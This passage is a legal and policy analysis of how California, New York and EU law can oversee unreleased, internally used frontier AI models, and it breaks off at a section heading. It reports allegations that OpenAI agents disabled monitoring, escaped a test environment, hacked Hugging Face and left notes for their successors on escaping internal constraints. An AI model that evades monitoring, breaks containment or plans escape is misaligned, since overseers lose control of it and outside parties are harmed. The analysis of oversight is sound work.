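Real cases may be no easier to classify. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites the attorney general as saying that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had found internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Agents that actually did so would meet the part of the definition about subverting controls. The developer is the first to judge whether they also used deception and materially increased catastrophic risk. If it concludes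 that the incident does not qualify, the state receives no report to question.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours. In both states the limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under California's SB 53, developers must send these urgent reports to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police. An ordinary California report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language, and state whether it was associated with internal use.

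Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they do not have to provide a framework or internal-use summaries, and SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A lab that trained a very large model but sold nothing could therefore stay below the $500 million revenue threshold and have to report very little to California about its internal use.

### Who reads the reports

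In California, developers send both the summaries and the incident reports to Cal OES. It must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but SB 53 does not require it to review the summaries. It must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES or the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

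The public will eventually get some information from the annual report that the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must make to the legislature on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date, a year after the law came into force. These reports may help legislators decide whether to change the law, but they will not alert anyone to a problem with a particular model.

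New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and internal-use summaries through separate channels. It may share them with other government bodies, including the attorney general. It has more authority than Cal OES. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the office's rule-making and enforcement authority as broad. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, the office will enforce certain provisions against large developers itself, while the attorney general enforces others. The office can also accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's.

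The Department of Financial Services routinely examines banks and insurers, but its power to do so comes from the banking and insurance laws. The RAISE Act is part of the state's General Business Law, so the new office can't assume it may examine AI developers in the same way. The office's best tool is probably its power to make rules. It could try to require developers to attach the test results behind each internal-use summary, which would give its staff something to check. A rule that let the staff run their own tests would be much harder to defend in court, because the Act doesn't provide for such tests.

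### Penalties

Under SB 53, California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow the developer's own framework, and making a prohibited false statement. New York's cap rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

The maximum EU fine for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. California's attorney general would have to prove several hundred separate violations to obtain a similar sum. SB 53 does not specify whether a failure that continues for months counts as one violation or many, so the real maximum is uncertain. A $1 million fine for one violation is 0.005 per cent of $20 billion in revenue, and would hardly deter a company that expected to gain a month on its competitors by skipping a safety review. A public finding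 that the company had lied to the state could cost it more than the fine, especially if it sells to governments and banks.

### What a subpoena can obtain

Attorneys general have investigative powers that predate laws on frontier AI. Sections 11180 and following of California's Government Code let the head of a state department investigate violations of the law and matters within the department's jurisdiction. The attorney general heads the state's Department of Justice, so he can use these sections to issue an investigative subpoena, which compels a company to hand over documents or give testimony before any lawsuit is filed. The subpoena can cover physical objects and almost any recorded information, including emails and computer logs. He can also send written questions.

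Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general take action against businesses that engage in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. It also lets the attorney general issue subpoenas while preparing a case.

California requires very little suspicion for an investigative demand. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the state's Supreme Court compared an investigating department to a grand jury, which may look into a matter merely to satisfy itself that nobody is breaking the law. The department must have authority over the subject, its demands must be definite enough to answer, and the information must be reasonably relevant. Under this standard, California's attorney general could probably have demanded every large developer's records of internal use on the day SB 53 took effect, to check them against the companies' frameworks. New York courts also look for authority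 and relevance, as well as some factual basis for the inquiry.

| | California subpoena | EU request for information | EU evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can produce | Existing records, objects, written answers and sworn testimony | Documents and other information | Results of the AI Office's own tests |
| Grounds needed | A lawful inquiry and relevant, definite demands | A connection to a duty in the AI Act | Insufficient information from the provider, or a systemic risk to investigate |
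| Who gathers the evidence | The company, although investigators can question witnesses | The company | The testers |
| If the company refuses | The attorney general asks a court to order compliance | The Commission can impose a fine | The Commission can impose a fine |

Unlike the AI Office, California can require a model provider's employees to answer questions. An engineer who switched off a monitor, for example, could have to explain under oath who told her to do it and what the agent did next. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so many likely witnesses live within easy reach of a California court.

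But a subpoena can obtain only what people know and what the company has recorded. If nobody has tested whether an internal agent would sabotage its successor's training, no document or witness can supply the answer, though an evaluation might. The attorney general might argue that a model's weights are a record the company must hand over, but the company would fight the demand, and the state would need hardware and specialists to run the model.

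The state has more options once it sues. California's Code of Civil Procedure lets each side inspect, copy, test or sample the other's electronically stored information. In principle, a judge could use this rule to let the state's experts test an unreleased model. But the judge would control the conditions, and the attorney general would first need enough evidence to sue.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are therefore "disclosure-only" laws as far as model tests go, but state officials can see more than developers choose to send them.

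### California's investigation of OpenAI

State attorneys general began using their general powers after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 3 August, the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records, relying on consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Neither California nor New York signed the letter.

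The records listed in the letter are a good guide to what an investigator would want from inside a lab. They include everything on the unreleased model involved, any earlier intrusion by an OpenAI agent, and staff complaints or recommendations about safeguards. The letter also lists notes that, according to press reports, an agent had left for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The letter does not compel OpenAI to hand over anything, but the attorneys general warned that the company could face court sanctions if it failed to preserve the material and litigation followed. The AI Office has no express power to order a model provider to keep its records.

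California went further when Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he said that developers must ensure their models do not perpetrate or enable cyberattacks, "either during model testing and development" or once in service. He evidently did not think a model had to be released before he could investigate. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, a company spokesperson said OpenAI looked forward to providing information.

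Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, the subpoenas had the same weakness as a request for information, because OpenAI chose what to send and the state still had few internal records after about seven weeks.

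According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, and that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations, but if the figures are right and count the same kind of event, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had. Investigators can't tell from a total alone which incidents were dangerous.

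OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the attorney general's office. He also complained that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had identified.

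The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions, but not SB 53. This is a little surprising, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 penalises large developers that do not follow their frameworks. But to bring a claim under SB 53, he would have to show that those policies were part of the published framework. It may also be easier to persuade a judge that letting agents attack other people's computers is a public nuisance than that an incident without injuries met SB 53's definitions. A breach of SB 53 could also support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

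The civil penalties are even smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000. But the court might count misleading statements to customers separately, which would make the total much higher.

The court orders Bonta wants would affect OpenAI more than the penalties. He is seeking an injunction that would make the company monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also wants it to give up profits from the practices he considers unlawful. The injunction would apply directly to work on unreleased models. California can seek it without testing the model first, but must convince a judge to grant it. Under the AI Act, the Commission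 could order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after completing an evaluation.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has made a broader request, asking a court to temporarily halt OpenAI's frontier-model work unless an outside party oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

### State laws that add outside checks

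Illinois has gone beyond self-reporting. Its SB 315 is the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Annual audits begin in 2028. An auditor who can see a company's records and interview its staff could notice that the company's summary left out an inconvenient test, which officials in California or New York could not do from the summary alone.

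An annual audit could still come too late to detect unsafe internal use before release. A developer could start using a model internally just after one audit and release it six months later, before the next. The audit's reliability would also depend heavily on who chose and paid the auditor, as it does in corporate accounting.

California added two measures on outside checks in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Senator Jerry McNerney originally introduced SB 813 to let the state designate private organisations that would certify AI models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 to create a public register of AI auditors, with rules for their conduct. Both bills were first meant to provide checkers the public could trust. But even trustworthy auditors would learn little about internal use unless developers were also required to give them access.

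President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, and California was still bringing cases against AI developers under its own laws in November 2026.

### The case for disclosure, and the reply

In 2024, California's legislators passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to recommend an alternative. After the group published its report, legislators passed SB 53, a disclosure law. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

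The lighter burden won support from companies that might otherwise have fought the bill. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* reports that Anthropic openly supported it and that OpenAI and Meta commented on it approvingly. The lobbying group Chamber of Progress still warned that the law could discourage startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz feared that it would slow innovation and help the largest companies. The state also has money at stake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

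Another argument for requiring only a summary is that it protects trade secrets. A developer's training methods and evaluations are very valuable to its competitors, and Kwon and Casper accept that companies have reason to fear leaks, security breaches and disclosure through public records laws. A leaked summary would do less harm if it omitted the technical details. Developers may also be more candid in a document that won't expose their methods.

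It is also unclear who would do the testing. Cal OES prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's regulator specialises in banks and insurers. An agency without specialists could spend months on a badly designed evaluation and then wrongly reassure the public. If it can't test models competently, it may do better to collect information that journalists, researchers and employees can use. A published framework at least gives an employee something specific to compare with what she sees at work.

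Kwon and Casper reply that other industries have dealt with the same difficulties. Banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators see highly sensitive information and keep it confidential. California's Government Code already forbids officials from revealing what they learn from subpoenaed private records, except in court proceedings and a few other cases. Trade secrets are a good reason to restrict who sees the evidence behind a summary, but not to keep it from everyone in government.

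The argument about burden is also weaker for the companies these laws mainly affect, which have revenues above $500 million. The largest already run extensive safety tests. Kwon and Casper suggest building on California's summaries by requiring the underlying evaluation data and methods. This would be much less work for a developer than producing new evidence, since it would mostly be sending material it already had.

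A more serious objection is that states may lack the expertise to interpret evaluation data. They could hire specialists, share them with one another or appoint outside experts, as the Commission can. Illinois has chosen to rely on auditors.

Senator Scott Wiener of California, who wrote SB 53, and Assemblymember Alex Bores of New York, who wrote the RAISE Act, now want more verification. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, they joined Didech in asking the leading labs to negotiate a safety pact that independent third parties would verify. They said the pact would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could currently act.

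## Whether each law reaches a model that has not been released

The powers described so far are of little use before a release unless the law covers unreleased models. The California and New York statutes do, because they explicitly mention internal use. The AI Act doesn't mention it, and there are credible arguments both for and against reading the Act to cover unreleased models.

### The case that the AI Act stops at release

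Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put one into service. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing on the market. In the definitions that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this means supplying the model for the first time, for distribution or use on the EU market, "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service includes supplying a system for the company's "own use", but that definition covers only systems.

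A developer that lets its engineers work with a new model has not supplied it to any market in the ordinary sense. The legislators also applied a phrase covering a developer's own use to systems but not to models in the same sentence, so the omission looks deliberate.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". That closely describes the model behind an internal research agent. If the exclusion applies, the model is not legally a general-purpose AI model, so the Commission cannot test it or demand information about it in its own right.

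Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system from the Act until it reaches the market or enters service. A developer could describe nearly everything that happens in its laboratory as research, testing or development.

### The argument from Recital 97

The fullest reply comes from Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter for a legal commentary on the Act. His main argument relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. It has five steps:

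1. The model inside the company is a general-purpose one.
2. The developer has built it into an AI system by connecting it to software, tools and data.
3. By making that system available to its own staff in the EU, the developer puts the system into service.
4. Under Recital 97, a company's own model "should be considered to be placed on the market" once it is part of a system that the company has put into service.
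5. No exemption applies.

Few developers could dispute that their best internal models are general-purpose. Some models are specialized, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, but the Code of Practice treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk in general-purpose models. Pistillo accepts that a model outside any working system stays outside the Act. This does little to weaken his argument, because a model cannot do much research until someone connects it to other software. For example, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve runs on the company's Gemini models, and the company reported that AlphaEvolve had made training those models more efficient.

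The Act does not define "supply", which Pistillo takes to mean making available. The word is an awkward fit for giving a company's own engineers access, but a definition that includes own use must allow a company to supply itself. The words "in the Union" are harder to interpret, and Pistillo admits that nobody knows how courts will read them. His example is a developer that gives access to staff in its EU offices.

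If courts accepted only the first three steps of the argument, the AI Office's new powers to inspect systems could still cover an internal system that a developer has put into service, even if the rules for models did not cover the model inside it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from systems to models, because that step depends on a recital. Pistillo cites the Court of Justice for the principle that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule. But he rejects a broad reading of Recital 109, whose wording would exempt more research than the articles do, because a recital cannot override an article. A developer's lawyers could use the same principle against Recital 97, arguing that Article 2(1)(a) deliberately leaves out developers' own use of models and that a recital cannot put it back.

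The Commission could answer that Recital 97 only explains what counts as placing a model on the market, which the articles leave fairly open. Pistillo suggests, more speculatively, that legislators saw no need to mention putting models into service because the recital already covered it.

He also argues that it would be absurd for internal general-purpose models and the systems around them to fall outside the Act, because it would then regulate a company's weaker internal tools but not its most powerful ones. But excluding the model need not exclude the system, so the anomaly may be smaller than it sounds.

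Pistillo also makes an argument that does not rely on Recital 97. An EU regulation on products linked to deforestation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. If the AI Act used "commercial activity" in the same way, a company could place a model on the market by using it in its own business. But as he concedes, this would leave very little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, so he is right to prefer the recital.

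In an earlier summary of the argument, Apollo Research said the case for excluding internal models did not seem persuasive, but Pistillo's 2026 chapter calls the question open.

### Research on a model and research by a model

Articles 2(8) and 3(63) cannot settle the dispute by themselves, because the exclusion in Article 3(63) ends when the company places the model on the market, and the dispute is about whether it has done so. If giving staff an internal system counts as placing the model on the market, the exclusion ends that day; otherwise it lasts until release. Each side can accuse the other, with some justification, of assuming its conclusion.

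Pistillo has a better answer to Article 2(8). He reads it as exempting the development of a model, but not the work a model does once it is in service. On this reading, if a developer uses Model A to design Model B, the article exempts the development of B but not the use of A, which is already in service.

This distinction is clear enough with two models, but it is harder to apply when a developer uses a model it is still training. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of using several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Those snapshots were in development and in use at once. A developer could claim the exemption for the training while the Commission claimed jurisdiction over the use, and both might rely on the same log file.

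Article 3(63) is a harder obstacle for the Commission because its wording fits research done by a model as well as research on one. Recital 97 narrows the exclusion to models whose "sole purpose" before release is research, development or prototyping. Under that wording, a model that also drafted contracts for the legal department would lose the exclusion. However, the word "sole" appears only in the recital, so the dispute over how far a recital can affect the meaning of an article would arise again.

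### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) permanently exempts models and systems that a company has built and put to use specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This doesn't cover a model that a developer uses as a research agent but also intends to sell, because research isn't that model's sole purpose. Recital 25 adds that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even if people use them for research, and it treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research.

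The Act defines neither kind of research. Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. Research for products and processes can extend to pilot plants and full-scale production. A weight limit cannot apply to AI, but he draws two tests from the comparison, the scale of the research and its purpose.

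On this approach, the exemption would cover "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave to study the behaviour. It would also cover models built for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a neural network. Training methods that fix weaknesses in current products would count as product-oriented, as would software that gets more work out of a company's chips.

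Pistillo acknowledges that both tests have problems. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific, and one of its collaborations has about 3,000 authors, so research can't be disqualified for its size alone. The EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Purpose is also unreliable, since a learning method that began as pure research could become the basis of a product a year later.

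Article 2(6) has a further loophole because it exempts models *or* systems. A developer could build a system around a general-purpose model solely for scientific research and argue that the system is exempt even though the model is not. It would still have to show that the research was scientific. Kwon and Casper conclude, as Pistillo does, that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. A laboratory that sells nothing would have a better claim, at least until it began preparing a product.

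### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 contains an exception that could defeat much of Pistillo's argument, though he mentions it only in a footnote. The duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The exception would cover a model that summarised meetings for its developer's staff. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that helped to build the company's next commercial model.

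The developer would say that its research agent may be convenient but is hardly essential. Its customers use the current model, which would work just as well if the agent were switched off. The next model isn't yet a product, and human researchers built the company's earlier models.

The Commission could reply that the company's business is supplying new models, and that research on the next one is part of providing it. If the staff could not produce that model without the agent, the agent is essential in any normal sense. Recital 97 does not specify whether the product must already exist, or whether "essential" means that the company could not manage at all without the agent or would only fall years behind.

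The Commission's reply becomes stronger as a company automates more of its research. The hypothetical developer whose agents design and run nine in ten experiments would struggle to argue that those agents are inessential. The other hypothetical developer, which gave an unreleased model administrator credentials and used it only to tidy up old code, would have a much better claim to the exception, even though it is the one using its model unsafely. The exception depends on how much a company relies on a model, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous that use is.

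A developer would also lose the exception if the internal work affected people's rights. An agent that read customers' private conversations to prepare training data probably would affect their rights, and one that assessed employees might. An agent that worked only on code and chip schedules probably wouldn't, unless it escaped from the developer's systems.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a question-and-answer page written before the Code of Practice was final, accepts that the Act can reach a model through an internal system that contains it. The page also cites Recital 97 for a further condition on the exception, that the model must not be one with systemic risk. On this reading, a developer could not use the exception for a frontier model, even for inessential work.

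That would help the AI Office considerably, since the models most likely to automate AI research are also the most likely to pose systemic risk. But it only removes an exception, so the Commission would still need to show that the developer had put a system into service in the EU, and that a recital could make this count as placing a model on the market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, are more restrained. Section 3.1.2 lists nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight involve making the model available to others, for instance through an API, a download or an app. The ninth is using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

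This example supports covering a model without proof that the developer built it into a system. Pistillo cites it as apparent confirmation of his broad reading of "placing on the market", but he quotes only the words about internal processes and omits the limits on which processes count. The example supports covering some internal use, perhaps including research for the next commercial model. The guidelines also do not repeat the Q&A's condition about systemic risk. A developer could argue that the Commission had changed its position, though a list of examples is weak evidence of that.

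The guidelines require a case-by-case assessment in light of the Act's definitions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The AI Office therefore has a defensible basis for asking a developer about essential internal work in the EU, and the developer has one for refusing and going to court.

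### Duties that begin before release

Other duties cover models that a developer intends to sell. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, sale or use. These risks can include dangerous behaviour while only staff have access. Pistillo warns against confusing these duties with the question of whether internal use alone brings a model within the Act.

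The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that gives the model its general abilities. Smaller experimental runs beforehand do not count. Once the large run starts, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at intervals and before important decisions. Measures 1.2 and 4.2 of the Code of Practice apply the same approach to signatories, who promise to continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.

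The Commission also expects a provider to estimate such a model's training compute before starting the large training run. If the estimate reaches the threshold for systemic risk, the provider has two weeks from that point to notify the Commission, even if training has not finished. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the company calculated it. The Commission thus learns that a large model is coming, but not how the company's staff will use it.

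Article 2(8), however, excludes development before a model is on the market, so it is unclear how a provider can have duties towards a model at that stage. One possible answer is that the duties become enforceable on release, when the provider must show that it had been managing risks since pre-training began. The Commission could then punish a developer for reckless internal use, but only after the release.

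The European Commission takes a broader view. It says in its Q&A that some duties apply while a model "intended for" the market is still being developed, and it names notification, documentation and the management of systemic risk. The AI Office expects discussions with providers to start early in development. This reading fits the notification duty, which would serve little purpose if it applied only after release. It is less certain that the Commission could order a developer to hand over a full risk assessment of an unfinished model, because Article 2(8) makes no express exception for Article 55.

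These duties also depend on what the developer plans to do with the model. A company could say that it hadn't yet decided whether to release a model in Europe. This would be risky, because if it later released the model there, it would have to account for the whole period since pre-training. If it never released the model there, the duties for models intended for sale would not help the Commission.

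### What "extensively internally" means in the state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid this argument about markets. Both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and deal with internal use separately. But the provision on reviewing risk assessments applies when a developer decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and Kwon and Casper object to that last phrase, which is undefined.

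"Extensively" could refer to how long staff have used a model, how many of them use it, how much of the company's infrastructure it can reach, or how much the company relies on its work. These measures can conflict. If a thousand employees use one model to polish their emails and six researchers let another run the training cluster overnight, the second use is probably more dangerous, but a developer that counted users would call only the first extensive.

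Extensive use also does not always begin on a particular day. If staff adopted a model gradually, as Anthropic's staff did with the snapshots of Opus 4.6, a developer might never reach a point at which its own rules clearly required a review. It could put a numerical threshold in its framework, which it would then have to follow, or leave the threshold vague and decide later.

Kwon and Casper describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory duties, which makes the gap sound larger than it is. The word "extensive" appears in the provision on reviewing assessments before a decision, but not in the provisions they cite on managing risk from internal use, confidential internal-use summaries and incident reports. A developer could therefore postpone a formal review by claiming that it used a model only lightly, but it would still have to report any assessment of the risks from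 that use.

The RAISE Act also covers only models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in New York. A released model with customers in New York would easily qualify, but an unreleased one might not if a company trained it in Texas and used it only in San Francisco. But "in part" is broad, so a few researchers working from a Manhattan office might be enough. Kwon and Casper identify no comparable limit in SB 53.

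### Four unreleased models

The table applies the three laws to a large developer whose models exceed the compute thresholds. The New York answers assume that the RAISE Act is in force. The last column covers requests for information under the AI Act.

| Unreleased model | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Can a request about a released model ask about it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor awaiting release in the EU | Probably covered during development | Covered | Covered if any of the activity is in New York | Yes, where the two models are connected |
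| Model never meant for release | Covered only if internal use counts as placing it on the market | Covered | Same | Only where it is connected to a released model |
| Altered version of a released model | Covered as the same model | Covered | Same | Yes, directly |
| Model used only by staff in the United States | Not covered by that use alone, but covered if intended for the EU market | Covered | Not covered if all activity is outside New York | Yes, where the two models are connected |

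Under Article 91, the Commission's questions must relate to a duty in the Act. A request about a released model can therefore extend to an unreleased one that has some bearing on it. For example, the developer may have used the unreleased model to build, test or monitor the released one, or may be using the released one to build its successor. Signatories to the Code of Practice must already describe such uses in their Model Reports, and Recital 110 mentions models that train other models in discussing systemic risk.

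A connection lets the Commission ask about it, but would not by itself bring the unreleased model under the Act or entitle the AI Office to test that model. Where their laws cover the unreleased model, state attorneys general can investigate its internal use directly.

### The successor awaiting release

Suppose a developer has trained a new model from scratch, plans to sell it in Europe in four months, and already uses it for research. The developer should have notified the Commission before or during training. In the Commission's view, the developer must also already be managing the model's systemic risks, so the AI Office could ask about the new model itself. The developer's best objection would be that Article 2(8) still exempts a model in development. If staff in the EU already use the model in a working system, the Commission could also use the argument from Recital 97.

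If the developer resisted, a request about its current commercial model might be safer. The Commission could lawfully ask whether that model had written the successor's training code, what permissions it had and who reviewed the results. It could also ask whether the successor was now testing or monitoring the commercial model. But to demand every risk test on the successor, the Commission would need a better justification than that both models belonged to the same company.

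California's requirements for frameworks and internal-use summaries apply to the successor before its release. The developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it deploys that model externally.

### The model never meant for release

A company might never release a model because it was too dangerous to sell, too expensive to run for customers, or too useful to share with competitors. The duties for models intended for the market would then not apply. The Commission would have to base its authority on the model's internal use, through either Recital 97 or the guidelines' example of essential internal processes.

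The AI Office's case for reaching an unreleased model would be strongest if the model did most of the work of building the company's commercial products. If the developer sold those products to Europeans, its claim that the research behind them was inessential would probably be challenged. A model used only for basic scientific experiments would be much harder to reach, and one built solely for such experiments might be exempt under Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act.

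The Commission could use a request about a commercial model to ask whether a permanently internal model had trained or monitored it. But if the company had released nothing in the EU, there would be no commercial model to ask about. Safe Superintelligence could be in this position for years if it keeps to its plan. SB 53 covers permanently internal models without these difficulties, but a company with no sales would fall below the revenue threshold for internal-use summaries.

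### The altered version of a released model

A developer may remove the safeguards from a released model, train it further on private code, and give the result only to its researchers. Under the AI Act, this altered version is clearly not a new model. The European Commission treats any further development by the provider after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. The provider's duties therefore already apply to the altered version, and the exclusion for models not yet on the market no longer applies.

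The guidelines' threshold for new models applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The original developer can use more than that and still have the same model.

The Commission could therefore ask what safeguards the internal version lacked and what permissions it had. Under the same rule, if a developer gave a new version number to a model that reused the old one's pre-training run, the Commission could treat both as one model. It is less clear whether the rule would cover smaller models that the company had distilled from a larger one. The guidelines list distillation as one reason why it is difficult to say where a model begins and ends, and they state only that the Commission takes a broad view.

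Both states' laws also cover the internal use of altered frontier models. They let a developer define in its framework which changes are substantial enough to require new disclosures, so it could treat the removal of safeguards as a minor change. It would still have to manage the risks of using the altered version.

### The model used only in the United States

The argument from own use is much weaker if no one in the EU uses the internal system. Article 3(11) refers to own use "in the Union", so a system used only in San Francisco would not be put into service in the EU. A developer with a Paris office could keep its most sensitive system outside this part of the Act by blocking the Paris staff's access.

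Pistillo identifies Article 2(1)(c) as another way the EU's law might apply. It covers AI systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it, which might include an American company's research agent if the company shares the agent's results with European colleagues. But the provision applies to systems, and it doesn't mean that the company has placed the underlying model on the market, so the AI Office would gain little authority over the model itself.

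The guidelines' example of essential internal processes might still apply if the American system were necessary for a service that the company sold in Europe. The developer would object that Articles 3(9) and 3(10) require a model to be supplied on the EU market, and that it had supplied the model to nobody there. It could also point out that, in a related situation, the Commission does not treat a company as a model's provider if it supplies the model to another business outside the EU and clearly excludes distribution and use on the EU market.

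The location of the staff matters much less if the company plans to sell the model in Europe, because the duties during development have no exception for work in California. The Commission could also ask an American provider about any US-only model that was used to help build or monitor one of its products on the EU market.

SB 53 would apply to all this work in San Francisco. New York's law would not apply if the company developed and operated the model entirely outside the state. But if an engineer ran the model from her home in Brooklyn, New York could argue that its law applied.

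## What would prompt a regulator to look, and how late

Even where a law covers an unreleased model, someone at the regulator has to decide to ask about it. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use creates a circular problem for regulators.

### The circularity argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. A regulator can use a power to demand information only if it knows whom to ask and what to ask for.
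2. It learns this about released models from users, researchers, competitors and the launch itself.
3. Internal use produces no such signals, so the regulator hears only what the developer chooses to disclose.
4. To show that the law covers an internal model, the regulator needs to know the model's training compute, capabilities and uses. It cannot compel the developer to reveal these until it has shown that the law covers the model.
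5. The power therefore lies idle until an insider talks, something goes wrong or the developer releases the model.

Kwon and Casper think that under the proposed federal law they use as their example, a company could illegally run a highly capable internal system for years without anyone finding out.

Having to prove first that the law applies is less of a problem under the laws now in force. The Commission and California's attorney general can write to OpenAI or Google without first proving anything about a secret model.

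Internal use can produce outside signals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing, and outsiders noticed because containment had failed. But research agents that stay inside their sealed environments don't affect outsiders, so a company could automate most of its research without prompting a complaint.

### Asking every leading developer

A regulator doesn't need a tip-off if it can routinely question all the leading developers, of which there are few. In August 2026, the Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, cited in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

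The regulator doesn't need to know the name of a secret model either. Every few months, it could ask each company to list the models above the compute threshold that its staff had used, along with each model's permissions and safeguards. The regulator must specify the information it wants in a request under Article 91, but this description is probably specific enough.

The AI Office already has a less formal version of this. The European Commission says the office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, and that it prefers to check compliance through these talks and use its formal powers only when they fall short.

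Routine questions would also give the AI Office the baseline that Christoph recommends and that Kwon and Casper say regulators lack. If it asked the same questions in January, April and July, it would at least notice in July that a company's agents had stopped needing a person's approval to start training runs.

This reply doesn't help with a developer that nobody has heard of, and the Commission has little legal basis for questioning a known developer that sells nothing in Europe. Each answer describes the company only as it was on the day the answer was written. If the Commission questions ten companies, officials have ten sets of answers to read, and an answer that omits the most important model can look like a complete one.

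Still, for the companies most likely to automate their research soon, the reply largely defeats the circularity argument. The regulator can question them at any time, but it has no sign of when to ask or which answers to doubt.

### Signals that reach the AI Office

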